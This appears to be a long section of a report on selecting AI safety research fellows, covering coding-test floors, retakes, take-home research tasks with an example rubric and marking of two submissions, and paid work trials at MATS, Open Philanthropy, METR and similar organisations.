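If the test has a validity of .33, the floor saves reviewers from reading 200 applications but screens out 7 strong researchers. Keeping only the top fifth saves them from reading 800 but screens out 61. The loss per application removed grows as the pass mark rises, from about 7 strong researchers per 100 applications when cutting the pool from 800 to 500, to about 11 per 100 when cutting it from 500 to 200.

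Using the score as one input lets strong applicants make up for slow coding. If the programme averaged the coding score with another equally valid measure unrelated to it and took the top 200, it would keep 49 of the 100 strong researchers instead of 39.

In practice, measures overlap, so the benefit is usually smaller. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* looked at 676 empirical applicants who had coding scores. The composite alone had an AUC of 0.677 for predicting which applicants at least one stream would rank. Adding the coding score raised the AUC to 0.688, with an uncertainty range of −0.020 to +0.039 for the change.

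A high coding score can also advance applicants who did not qualify by the normal route, as it did for 14 people in Summer 2026. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked 5 of them (36%), compared with none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced normally. MATS concluded that the special route added clear value.

That comparison is too generous to the coding-score route, because the 14 people at the bottom had an average composite of 0.06 on the 0–4 scale, while those who came in through their coding scores averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone in stage 3. A fairer comparison is with all empirical stage 3 applicants, 19% of whom were ranked by streams. The uncertainty range around the 36% is 16% to 61%, which includes 19%, so the route may have done no better than the normal one. However, letting in 14 people takes little extra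 work, and the programme doesn't lose anyone it would otherwise have kept.

A programme can use data from earlier rounds to set a minimum score. MATS checked how often streams ranked applicants at each level of the composite score, found that they almost never ranked anyone in the bottom tenths, and recommended a floor at around the 30th to 40th percentile of stage 3. The same method would work for a coding score, provided the people ranking applicants have not seen that score, which could influence their rankings (criterion contamination). Someone should also review applicants just below the floor by hand, since a single bug may have put them there.

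### The effect of being watched

Some programmes use a live coding interview instead of the automated test, or after it, in which the applicant solves a problem while explaining it to an interviewer. Behroozi, Shirolkar and colleagues (2020), in *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?*, randomly assigned 48 computer science students to solve a whiteboard problem either in front of an interviewer or alone. The watched students performed less than half as well and showed more stress.

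The watched group also had to think aloud and the private group did not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an audience from the effect of talking while working. Behroozi's dissertation, *Toward Fixing Bad Practices in Software Engineering Hiring Process*, compares the technical interview to the Trier social stress test, which researchers have used for decades to induce stress reliably. In that test, people give a talk and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience.

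Being watched may affect some candidates more than others. According to NC State's *Tech Sector Job Interviews Assess Anxiety, Not Software Skills*, every woman in the watched group failed and every woman in the private group passed. The watched group included only five women, and the researchers say firm conclusions would need a larger sample.

A proctored online test, where software records the applicant but nobody is in the room, falls between the two conditions. The closest evidence is from *Asynchronous Technical Interviews* (Behroozi, Parnin and Brown, 2022), in which 24 students recorded their screens and voices while solving a problem alone and thinking aloud. Their code passed 79% of the test cases on average, against 53% for the 24 watched students from the earlier trial.

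This is weaker evidence than the 2020 trial. The two groups solved different problems, and the recorded students had an hour while the watched ones had 30 minutes. Some of the gap could come from time pressure or easier problems, and neither study tested the effect of the time limit separately. Still, the recorded students did well while thinking aloud, which suggests that the audience was a large part of the problem in 2020.

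Mentors who want to hear an applicant's reasoning can let them solve the problem alone and then explain the finished code, one of the changes the 2020 paper recommends.

### Practice, retakes and shared scores

Practice improves scores on most selection tests. *Retesting in selection*, a meta-analysis of 50 studies with 134,436 participants, found that people who retook a cognitive ability test gained .26 standard deviations on average, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The gains were larger for people who were coached or took an identical version of the test. *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002), a study of 4,726 applicants for law enforcement jobs, found that scores rose on the second attempt and again on the third.

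Those were not coding tests, but there is little reason to expect coding tests to be harder to practise for. CodeSignal publishes the format of its assessment, and joshnroy describes having a chatbot generate practice tests from that document, one level at a time. He concluded that people can improve their scores this way without necessarily becoming better engineers. MATS tells applicants to practise coding problems if their streams use a coding screen.

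Candidates differ in how much time they have to prepare for a timed coding assessment. Bell, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *How do Software Engineering Candidates Prepare for Technical Interviews?*, surveyed 131 people who were preparing for live coding interviews. Respondents spent an average of 6.5 hours a week preparing, with a median of 4, and 69 said that fitting it around other commitments made them anxious. Almost all respondents came from two interview-practice websites, so typical applicants probably prepare less.

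Retakes widen the gap between those who practise and those who don't. CodeSignal allows two attempts in any 180 days, provided the applicant has a new invitation. If a programme counts the better score, people with two attempts benefit from luck as well as practice. If a fifth of the variance in scores is random noise and the second attempt brings the usual gain of .26 standard deviations, an applicant whose true skill is exactly at the pass mark has a 50% chance of passing with one attempt and about an 86% chance with two.

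MATS used each applicant's highest score in its Summer 2026 analysis. It would be fairer to give everyone the same number of attempts or to average each applicant's scores. Averaging halves the gain from practice and removes the gain from picking the luckier result.

CodeSignal also lets people submit a score from a recent sitting, so someone applying to three fellowships that use the same 90-minute test can take it once. A programme that accepts shared scores should ask how many attempts the applicant made. It should also publish a full practice problem with its tests, like the locker example, so that everyone can practise before the attempt that counts.

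## Setting and marking a take-home research task

A take-home research task gives applicants a question rather than an exact specification, and they decide how to answer it. A reader can then see which experiments they chose and how they interpreted the results. The drawback is that someone who understands the research has to read every submission.

Some large employers still set take-home tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* reports that Anthropic will set one for two fellowships that start in January 2027.

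Anyone setting a take-home task has to decide whether applicants choose the question, how many hours they get, what they hand in, who marks it, how to use the marks in selection, and whether to give applicants feedback.

### An open question: Neel Nanda's task

Nanda's team works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained AI model's internal workings produce its behavior. Admissions to his stream run alongside the main MATS process, on an earlier timetable.

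In the round that closed on 29 August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on an interpretability problem of their choice. They sent him a write-up of what they had learned, with an executive summary that they could spend up to two more hours on. General learning beforehand didn't count towards the limit.

Applications for the next round, Summer 2026, were due by 23 December 2025 (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*). About 32 people would join a five-week online phase from 2 February, and about 8 of them would go on to 12 weeks in person from 1 June. Those numbers match the August round. The announcement doesn't describe the task, so the August 2025 instructions are the fullest recent account.

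Nanda therefore uses the take-home to choose the 32, and mostly chooses the final 8 by their work during the online phase. This affects how generous the marking should be, because a weak applicant who gets through takes up one of those 32 places for five weeks, while a strong applicant he turns away cannot take part in that round.

Nanda says he sets a 12-hour task because he wants to find the best applicants and not just those who look good on paper, though he says his judgement is still very noisy. He calls the task a fairly realistic simulation of research and has tried to make it useful to people he rejects. Some of them told him they had enjoyed it so much that they decided on a research career. People who resented the task were probably less likely to tell him.

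Newcomers do get through the selection, and five of Nanda's eight fellows in MATS's eighth cohort had little earlier experience of interpretability. Across his four cohorts up to August 2025, he took 33 people, including 9 machine-learning PhD students or recent graduates, 7 undergraduates, 5 former software engineers and 2 quantitative traders. We can't tell whether the task is equally fair to all these groups without knowing how many of each applied.

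### What Nanda looks for

His ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant states a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and writes up the result clearly. MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a set of mentor profiles from an earlier round, lists the qualities he looks for more fully and explains how an applicant can show them.

| Quality | How an applicant can show it |
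|---|---|
| Truth-seeking | Explain openly what they believe about the model and why |
| Practicality | Run experiments that turn up interesting things |
| Scepticism | Discuss the limits of the evidence and other ways to explain it |
| Agency and creativity | Include a good experiment that Nanda hadn't thought of |
| Intuition about models | Give their hypotheses and the reason for each experiment |

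Nanda gives little weight to enthusiasm because it is easy to fake. He wants people who are adequate at everything on the list or outstanding at one thing. He much prefers a small, rigorous claim to a fascinating one made with far too much confidence. He says newcomers often spend too long reading papers and too little time running experiments.

So the write-ups that do well should have a narrow question, results that bear on it, and conclusions that go no further than the results support. However, he accepts that some applicants will try many things and interpret the results afterwards, which needs care because some results may be striking only by luck. If an applicant runs 20 independent experiments with no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of producing a striking result by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − .95²⁰). A marker should therefore check how many experiments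 the applicant ran, including the ones that failed.

Nanda advises applicants to start with the obvious method. He warns, for example, that they can easily waste effort on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features, when a simpler method would work as well. He also tells them not to rush the write-up and encourages them to use language models. MATS's *Autumn 2026* forbids using language models in applications unless a particular test allows it.

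Applicants can take a problem from a long list he provides. *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, from an earlier round, includes one about reasoning models, which write out their working (a chain of thought) before they answer. The applicant keeps the first few lines of the working, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether the answer stays the same. This is a good take-home problem because a beginner can run the first experiment in an afternoon and the result isn't obvious in advance.

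### Three tasks with fixed questions

In the other tasks, every applicant gets the same question, so applicants differ only in how well they carry it out. The five-hour take-home from the Anthropic and OpenAI stream at MATS covers research engineering, the building work that experiments depend on. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* notes that the stream designed the task independently of MATS's own rubric. Applicants who got offers averaged 31.8 points, and those the stream rejected after the task averaged 22.2. This suggests the stream relied heavily on the score, but it doesn't show that the stream was right to do so.

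The research-taste exercise requires no engineering, so slow programmers are not at a disadvantage. Applicants read about a hypothetical research direction, which MATS calls the "nanobot scenario", and evaluate it in two parts. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports a score for each part, a final score and a label. Of 393 applicants, 55 exceeded expectations (average final score 64), 173 met them (53), 91 came near (46) and 50 fell below (35). The other 24 were flagged for misusing AI tools.

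Scores on the exercise had almost no relation to MATS's composite (a rank correlation of .03). The exercise could measure a kind of judgement that application materials don't show, but purely random marks would give the same result. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of .64 between scores on its two parts, so the marks aren't random, although some of the agreement could come from the same marker reading both parts.

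MATS suggests that the exercise could drop its second part to save applicants' time, because the two overlap. There is a cost to this that a simple calculation brings out. If both parts measure the same thing equally well, the reliability of one part alone is .64, and the reliability of the two together is

2 × .64 ÷ (1 + .64) = .78

A second part that repeats the first still averages out some of the luck, but it may not be worth the extra time, especially since the first part predicted streams' rankings as well as the final score did.

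The policy writing test measures written reasoning on its own. In Summer 2026, 82 people took it, and each response received an overall score with a generated rationale, which suggests that a language model marked them. Opportunities for Youth's *MATS Research Fellowship 2026* (2026), a listing on a site that collects such openings, says that policy applicants for Autumn 2026 took an analytical writing evaluation before reaching the streams. MATS has dropped that step for Winter 2027.

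| Task | Who chooses the question | Time allowed | What applicants produce | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's application task | Applicant | About 12 hours, at most 20, plus 2 for the summary | Write-up and executive summary | Nothing: choice of problem, execution, judgement and writing all count |
| Anthropic and OpenAI take-home | Stream | 5 hours | Research engineering | Execution |
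| Research-taste exercise | MATS | Not stated | Evaluation of a research direction | Judgement about research |
| Policy writing test | MATS | Not stated | Written answers | Argument and prose |

### Choosing the question, the hours and the hand-in

Letting applicants choose their own problem is closer to research, since choosing the problem is often the hardest part, but it makes fair marking hard. One applicant may fail at a difficult problem and another succeed at an easy one, and the marker has to guess how each would have done with the other's problem. Setting everyone the same question avoids this, but people who have seen it can pass it on. Reusing a question is a particular concern at a programme like MATS, which encourages rejected applicants to try again and often accepts people who have applied many times.

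A middle option is to offer five problems of similar difficulty, or to have applicants propose a project without carrying it out. Lee Sharkey, a MATS mentor then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used a written proposal as part of his selection. He listed example projects and predicted that devising a new one would, on average, neither help nor hurt an applicant's chances. He liked people who could come up with good research directions, but he expected most applicants to be worse than he was at finding ones that interested him.

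Whether to set a fixed or an open task should depend on what fellows will do. *Autumn 2026* includes a cybersecurity stream whose mentors assign the project and a biosecurity stream whose fellows have wide freedom to define their own. A fixed task would suit the cybersecurity stream, and an open one would suit the biosecurity stream.

The task should allow enough time for something to go wrong and for the applicant to recover, because much of research consists of this. In five hours, an applicant can build one experiment and fix it when it breaks. Twelve hours leaves time to abandon a bad idea and start on another. A programme that wants only an opinion on a research proposal can set a much shorter task.

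Besides the write-up, applicants should hand in their code, a short log of how they spent their time, and a few lines on what they already knew about the topic. A one-page summary at the front lets the marker read the main claim first and then check whether the rest supports it.

### Writing a rubric

A rubric lists the criteria and describes what earns each mark. An anchored rubric attaches a concrete description to each level, and preferably a real submission from an earlier round, so that the marker can compare one piece of work with another. Labels such as "good" and "excellent" aren't enough, because two markers can agree on a label and mean different things by it.

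The quickest way to write a rubric is to have two people separately mark about ten old submissions without one, then discuss the submissions they disagree on most. Their reasons become the rubric's anchors. A programme running its first round can use attempts by current staff instead of old submissions. Nobody should change the rubric after new submissions arrive, unless they re-mark any they have already marked.

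The following example rubric suits a 12-hour open task in interpretability. Markers score each criterion from 0 to 4, using 1 and 3 for work that falls between two descriptions. The maximum score is 40.

| Criterion | Weight | 0 points | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 2 | Nobody could answer it in the time | Clear, but the answer was predictable | Clear, uncertain and worth knowing |
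| Evidence | 3 | The experiments don't bear on the question | Relevant experiments, but an obvious rival explanation remains | The experiments rule out the main rival explanations |
| Conclusions | 3 | The claims go far beyond the results | The claims fit the results, with little on their limits | The claims fit, and the applicant points out the main weaknesses |
| Writing | 2 | A reader can't tell what the applicant did | A reader can follow it with effort | The summary alone makes the finding and its basis clear |

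### Marking two submissions

Suppose applicant A takes Nanda's problem about rewriting a chain of thought. She gives a small model 40 maths problems, cuts each solution off after the first quarter, half or three quarters, and has the model finish it ten times. The new answer matches the original 55%, 68% and 91% of the time, respectively. She then has the model solve each problem from scratch, a check many people would skip, and the answers match 50% of the time. This suggests that the first quarter of the working does little to determine the answer.

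She notes that the model always gets the easiest problems right, which raises all four figures, and that she has tested only one model. She also reports an experiment that failed. Her prose is plain, and one axis of her only chart is unlabeled.

Applicant B trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input, to predict when the model is about to admit a mistake. The probe is right 94% of the time. In a summary with elegant diagrams, B concludes that the model knows when it is wrong. But B never compares the probe with a classifier that always predicts "no mistake", which would also be right 94% of the time because the model admits a mistake after only 6% of its sentences.

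| Criterion | Weight | A | B | B, second marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Evidence | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Conclusions | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 31 | 20 | 15 |

If the pass mark is 22, A goes through easily. B's 20 is close enough to that for a second marker to read the submission, without seeing the first marks. The second marker thinks the main experiment has almost no value without the missing comparison and gives it a 1. B's average is 17.5, so B doesn't advance.

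Someone who read only the two summaries would probably have preferred B, who earned 8 of those first 20 points for writing.

### Combining the marks

A weighted total lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A programme can sensibly limit this by rejecting anyone who scores 0 for conclusions, whatever their total, because mentors can teach someone to label a chart much faster than they can teach someone to doubt a result they like.

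Using a total can also exclude people Nanda would take because they are outstanding at one thing. An applicant with 4 for evidence and 1 for everything else gets 12 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 19 and fails. A programme that shares his view could look again at every applicant with a 4 for question, evidence or conclusions, even if the total is below the pass mark.

### Blind marking and second markers

In blind marking, someone who isn't a marker replaces each name with a number and removes the CV, university, employer and links to personal pages. Markers shouldn't see coding scores either, or the programme can't tell what the take-home adds to the coding test.

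Blind marking conflicts with the reasonable aim of allowing for what applicants already knew. Nanda says he tries to do this for prior knowledge of interpretability, which requires knowing something about the applicant. A marker can still score the work blind by writing down the marks before reading what the applicant said about prior experience. Any adjustment then goes in a separate column, where others can see how large it was.

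Using two markers reduces the role of luck in the result. If two markers' totals correlate at .60, the usual figure for two supervisors rating the same employee, their average has a reliability of .75, by the same formula as for the two parts of the taste exercise. One marker would put about 78% of applicants on the same side of the median as the average of a great many markers would. Two markers would do so for about 83%.

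Marking everything twice doubles the work, so it makes more sense to double-mark the cases near the pass mark. The typical error in one marker's total is

spread of totals × √(1 − reliability)

If total scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of .60, the standard error of measurement is 5 × √(1 − .60), or about 3 points. With an average total of 20 and a pass mark of 22, about a third of applicants pass, and slightly under half of all submissions are within 3 points of the pass mark. Double-marking only those submissions should give much of the benefit of double-marking all of them, with about half the extra reading.

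The markers should also mark the same three submissions and compare their marks before they start on the rest. If one marker is consistently 4 points harsher than the other, a second reading of the borderline cases won't help the applicants whom the harsher marker has already put well below the cutoff.

### Giving feedback

Most of the work of giving feedback is writing it. A rubric greatly reduces that work, because a programme can send each applicant their marks on every criterion, the descriptions of those marks, and the range of totals that passed. The taste exercise already produces part-scores and labels that MATS could send. One sentence from the marker on the biggest weakness would help most applicants more than the rest combined. Applicant B, for example, would learn to compare a classifier with one that always gives the same answer.

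Feedback gives returning applicants an advantage when the question is fixed, because they learn what the markers reward. This matters less with an open question, because an applicant who has learned to check for other explanations has become a better researcher.

### How the marks go wrong

The limit on hours is the easiest rule to break, and nobody can see applicants break it. Even within the rules, applicants to Nanda's stream could spend anything from 12 to 20 hours. Someone with a full-time job and small children may manage only 12 and will compete with a student who used all 20. Programmes can plot marks against the hours in applicants' logs. If marks rise steadily with hours, the task is partly selecting for free time. A cluster of logs at exactly the maximum, or a submission with 40 finished experiments, suggests that some applicants exceeded the limit.

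A task that closes five hours after the applicant opens it enforces its time limit, but this format suits only short, fixed questions. For longer tasks, a strict word limit and a rubric that ignores the number of experiments reduce the advantage of working extra hours. Nanda lets people submit interpretability work they have already done and holds it to a higher standard, which is a fair way to treat work done without a time limit.

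Polished writing can pass for good judgement, as it nearly did with applicant B. In the taste exercise, the 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the top group's 64.4, so marks alone wouldn't have identified them. If a programme's marks for writing rise and fall with its marks for everything else, markers may be forming one general impression and applying it to every criterion. Marking one criterion at a time across all submissions makes this less likely. A programme can also rewrite a weak old submission in fluent prose, include it among the new ones, and see whether its marks go up.

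This problem is harder in policy tests, because writing is part of the work. SPAR, a programme that matches applicants with research mentors in AI safety, says that policy projects value strong writing, while technical ones usually look for coding, machine learning and intuition about models. The rubric for a policy test should still score the prose and the argument separately. One useful criterion is whether the applicant gives the strongest reason against their own recommendation, which is difficult to do with style alone.

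Knowledge of the subfield can look like talent, because someone who has spent six months reading about interpretability will know which questions are still open and which comparisons to run. Nanda's rule that general learning doesn't count towards the time limit lets newcomers catch up, but it also favours people who have weeks free to prepare. He narrows the gap by giving everyone the same folder of documentation, tutorials and key papers.

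A large difference in marks between people with and without earlier experience can be a sign of a bad task, but it isn't proof, since people with experience may be better researchers. A hypothetical scenario like the one in the taste exercise gives less of an advantage to people who have read the recent papers. For open tasks, a programme can first compare newcomers with one another and then decide how many to take.

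Markers tend to favour the kind of work they would do themselves. Nanda lists shared research taste among his criteria, though he advises applicants not to aim for it. His taste has also changed. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, since mid-2024 he has become more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer models completely, and more interested in applying interpretability to practical safety problems. An attempt at complete reverse-engineering would probably excite him less now than an equally good one would have in 2023.

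A mentor who will supervise the person for 12 weeks can legitimately prefer a particular research approach, but that preference should have its own line in the rubric so that it doesn't affect the marks for evidence. In a test that many streams share, the same preference is an error. Two signs of it are that markers from different research backgrounds disagree in a consistent direction, and that nearly everyone who passes has used the same method. The easiest way to check for it is to give the borderline submissions to a second marker from a different stream.

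## Running a paid trial

A paid trial lets the organisation comment on a person's work and see what they do next, whereas a take-home task produces one piece of work with no feedback along the way. A trial costs far more per person than any test, so organisations usually put it last and invite only people who did well on the earlier tests.

### What weeks of work can show

During a paid trial, a mentor can criticise an experiment and see a few days later whether the candidate has fixed it, defended it with a good reason or ignored the comment. Over several weeks something usually goes wrong, and the mentor can see whether the candidate finds another approach or gives up. If candidates work in pairs, the mentor can also see who shares half-finished results and who has trouble working with others.

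A trial also comes closer than a three-hour test to measuring typical rather than maximum performance. Trialists know someone is judging them, so they probably work harder than usual, and they can keep this up much more easily for two days than for three months.

Fellowships would particularly like to know how fast someone improves, because a fellow who starts slowly can still finish well. This takes the longest to measure. Suppose a mentor marks each trialist's work once a week on a 40-point scale, with a typical error of 3 points in each mark, and fits a straight line through the marks. The typical error in the estimated weekly improvement is

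error = 3 ÷ √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12)

where n is the number of weekly marks. The error is 4.2 points a week with two marks, 1.3 with four and 0.5 with eight. If a fast learner improves by 2 points a week and an average one by 1, a mentor comparing the two would correctly identify the fast learner 57% of the time after two weeks, 70% after four and 94% after eight. Real trials would do worse, since some weeks' work is harder than others. A trial of a week or two is therefore mostly another measure of how good someone already is.

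### Nanda's five-week online phase

About 32 people pass Neel Nanda's application task and enter his paid online phase. For the first three weeks they prepare part time by reading papers, going to talks and doing research projects of a few days with other participants, and they decide how to divide their time. For the last two weeks they work full time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chooses the final 8 or so largely on how well they did in the sprint.

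Nanda warns applicants that the phase is unstructured, since he is one person with more than 30 participants. It is therefore a better test of whether people can direct their own work than of how they respond to a mentor's criticism. That suits the 12-week programme fairly well, because each pair writes a paper and meets him for only an hour and a half a week.

Judging pairs makes it harder to tell who did what, and a strong researcher with a weak partner may be rejected. The problem is smaller if the partners stay together after the trial. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that the pairs Nanda accepted continued their sprint projects in the main programme. A programme that plans to split its pairs up afterwards should have everyone work with two or three partners during the trial.

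That winter Nanda accepted 30 people into the phase, and 10 went on. MATS staff report that 24 trainees received $4,800 each and another 15 took part unpaid because there wasn't enough funding. The total exceeds 30 because many people chose to follow the phase with no chance of a place. The staff take this as a sign that the phase is worth doing for its own sake, though it could equally show how keen people are to have contact with Nanda.

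The pay in later rounds is less clear. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which mixes details from several cohorts, gives $4,200 in one answer and $4,800 in another. The lower figure matches the programme stipend it also lists, $14,400 for 12 weeks. That is $1,200 a week, and the trial lasts two full weeks plus three half-time weeks. Paying 32 people $4,200 each would cost about $134,000, or $16,800 for each of the 8 who go on, which is more than a fellow's stipend for the programme itself.

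According to Ha, decisions for Summer 2026 were due in mid-March, about 11 weeks before the main programme began. This gave the people Nanda turned down time to arrange something else for the summer. If the main programme had followed directly after the decisions, they might have turned down other offers in the hope of a place they didn't get.

Nanda also tells applicants that some people find the competition very stressful. Participants are generally cooperative, partly because they need partners, but they all know that only about one in four will advance.

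### Open Philanthropy's three-month trial

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, ran a longer trial when it recruited research analysts in 2018. *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes a résumé screen, three paid remote work tests, an interview and then three months of work in person. Trialists received a salary, health insurance and help with moving and housing. Those who didn't get an offer received three months' severance pay.

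Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to a trial starting in September, and 12 took part. It hired 4 of them, plus one applicant who had done so well on the work tests that it hired them without a trial. Open Philanthropy described the recruitment as a full-year effort, from the announcement in February to the last hire by December.

Nearly all the trialists did the same large project, an evaluation of the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's grants on farm animal welfare. They also did one or more projects suited to their specialities. The programme also included seminars, a forecasting workshop and social events.

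In most cases the hiring committee didn't have a good idea of who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that the committee could find out in much less than four to six weeks, even with an improved trial. He thought this was partly because much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy, so there were no finished examples to show trialists and it was hard to tell them what good work looked like.

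The trial was also more stressful than the organisers had realised, and trialists were unsure how the committee would evaluate them. Some tasks were frustrating, and the committee learned little from them. Open Philanthropy decided it probably wouldn't run another trial on this scale soon, and planned to trial far fewer people each year, with a programme designed for each person.

The cost helps explain that decision. Paying twelve people for three months takes 36 months of salary. Severance for the eight who left adds another 24, assuming none of them had turned down an offer. The total is 60 months of salary, or 15 for each person hired from the trial, not counting the staff time spent supervising or the value of any work the trialists produced.

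Muehlhauser was relieved that fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew during the process. But most applicants never reached the three-month trial, so this doesn't show that such a trial puts few people off. Of the 17 who did reach it, 5 didn't take part. He doesn't explain why, and one may have been the person hired directly. The 1% also leaves out people who read about the trial and never applied.

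### Shorter trials at AI safety employers

METR's trial used to last a few weeks, according to an older form. Its *Careers* page now describes an in-person trial that typically lasts about two days. METR reimburses travel and lodging, and pays for the trial "subject to visa and other restrictions".

Two days is far less than Muehlhauser thought necessary, but candidates at METR may already have passed several other tests, so there is less left to find out. If the work is well defined, two days is probably enough to see whether someone can use the organisation's tools, ask sensible questions and get on with colleagues. It is too short to show whether they improve or persist.

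FAR.AI, another research non-profit, lists a longer trial in its Research Scientist posting than in its Research Engineer posting, which makes sense because research takes longer to judge. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research, uses a temporary post instead. Most of its team first joined as visiting researchers, so that both sides could judge the fit. ARC also hires directly into permanent positions, but with much higher requirements.

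| Organisation | Length of trial | Form | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, now | About 2 days | In person, on site | Paid where visa and other rules allow |
| FAR.AI, research engineer | Up to 1 week | Work trial after tests and interviews | Paid |
| FAR.AI, research scientist | 1–2 weeks | Work trial after tests and interviews | Paid |
| Nanda's stream at MATS | 5 weeks, 2 of them full time | Online, ending in a sprint in pairs | Stipend |
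| ARC | Typically 10 weeks | Visiting researcher post | Not stated |
| Open Philanthropy, 2018 | 3 months | In person, mostly shared projects | Salary, plus severance if not hired |

### What research on job tryouts found

Personnel psychologists have studied a similar method, the *job tryout*. The employer hires people after little screening, watches them work for about six to eight months and dismisses those who aren't good enough. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary gives job tryouts a validity of .44, a figure taken from Hunter and Hunter's 1984 meta-analysis.

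Surprisingly, in the same summary, months of watching someone do the job predicted later performance less well than a work sample or a cognitive ability test. One likely reason is that supervisors' judgements are noisy, however long they have had to form them. Schmidt and Hunter also warned that supervisors are reluctant to dismiss people whose work is marginal, and that they let the standard slip over time.

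The .44 estimate may be too high for a fellowship's trial. It comes from a 1984 meta-analysis whose figure for work samples later proved too high. If the same supervisor judged someone during the tryout and rated them later, the two ratings would agree partly because they came from one person, which is a form of criterion contamination. A five-week trial also gives a mentor much less to go on than a six-month one. Its participants have already passed a demanding selection, so they differ less from one another than people hired with little screening.

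Fellowships have one advantage over these employers, where people stay unless a supervisor dismisses them. Nanda's online phase and ARC's visiting posts end on a set date, so an undecided mentor has to make a case for keeping someone. Nanda also has a limited number of places, which makes it harder to lower standards out of kindness.

### Choosing the design

The length of a paid trial should depend on what the organisation wants to learn. Two days to a week is enough to check how someone works with colleagues, and two to five weeks lets a mentor see a small project from start to finish. Measuring improvement takes around two months, which is nearly the length of a fellowship, so a separate trial that long would make little sense for most fellowships.

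**Real or made-up work.** Trialists who do real work see what the job is like, and the organisation may get something useful from them. But one person's project may be much harder than another's, and confidential work can't go in a portfolio. Results are easier to compare when everyone does the same made-up task, but such a task takes effort to write and may not teach the organisation much, as Open Philanthropy found. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the same small task in the first week and then a real project, with a mentor's comments halfway through each.

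**People per place.** Trying out more people for each place improves selection, but each additional person improves it less and adds to the cost. The table assumes a generous validity of .44, scores and performance that follow a bell curve, and pay of $4,200 per person. The gain is how much better the chosen people would perform than the average trialist, in standard deviations of trialists' performance.

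| Trialists per place | Average gain | Trial pay per place filled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | .35 | $8,400 |
| 4 | .56 | $16,800 |
| 8 | .72 | $33,600 |

Going from two to four people per place adds .21 for $8,400, and going from four to eight adds .16 for another $16,800. Nanda's ratio of four to one looks defensible, particularly as he also wants to train the people he doesn't keep. A programme that mainly aims to catch mistakes can use a much lower ratio. The main MATS programme partly serves as this kind of trial for the extension that follows it, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied to the extension (MATS, *Summer 2026*).

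**Pay.** The simplest rule is to pay everyone the rate they would earn if they were kept on, prorated by hours. Open Philanthropy's severance pay also covered part of the risk of leaving a job.

Before the trial starts, the organisation should write down who will decide whom to keep, when, and on what evidence, and should tell the trialists. For a five-week trial, the mentor could mark how each person responded to comments, while a second researcher who hasn't met the trialists marks the final write-ups with names removed. The programme could then keep someone only if their write-up reaches a set mark and the mentor would choose to supervise them again. A second marker matters more here than for a take-home test, because by week five the mentor may like someone and want to avoid disappointing them.

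Trialists should also hear where they stand halfway through the trial. This gives weaker trialists time to improve or look for other work, and the mentor can see whether their work improves after the warning.

### People the organisation doesn't keep

Most trialists don't get a place, so the value of a trial depends heavily on what they leave with. The best evidence that a short job can help someone even if the employer doesn't keep them is a field experiment by the economist Amanda Pallais. *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014) starts from the problem that employers hire too few beginners, because the first employer pays to find out how good a worker is and other employers can then use that information for free.

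Pallais advertised 10-hour data-entry jobs on oDesk, an online marketplace, and 3,767 people who had asked for $3 an hour or less applied. She hired 952 of them at random and left each a public evaluation, either brief or detailed. Being hired substantially improved their later employment, and a detailed evaluation helped more than a brief one. Under plausible assumptions, the experiment's benefits to the whole market exceeded its cost.

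She chose people at random, so the improvement can't be due to her picking better workers. The result suggests that a programme should give each departing trialist a specific written assessment that they can show to others. An employer learns much more from "designed the control experiment that overturned the pair's first result" than from "completed a five-week trial".

The comparison with a fellowship is loose, however. Pallais's jobs ended for everyone, so nobody could read the end of the job as a rejection. Someone rejected after a trial may look worse to the next employer than if they had never taken part. A programme can reduce this risk by describing the trial as a short training post and letting participants decide whether to share their assessments.

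Nanda reports good results for people he didn't keep. In MATS's eighth cohort, five of them found other MATS mentors through the phase, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. The median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. These figures are Nanda's own and have no comparison group, but later employers can check the papers. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now mentors at MATS, has said he will interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take.

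Open Philanthropy offered to put some of its strongest unsuccessful applicants in touch with other employers. Muehlhauser thought several people it hadn't been able to take on could have excelled at Open Philanthropy, so even after a three-month trial, it probably rejected some people who would have done the job well.

### Wages, visas and time off work

An organisation that tries people out may legally become their employer. In the US, the Fair Labor Standards Act requires employers to pay at least the minimum wage for work they allow employees to do. A two-hour exercise that the organisation throws away is unlikely to count as employment, but a week spent fixing code it uses probably does.

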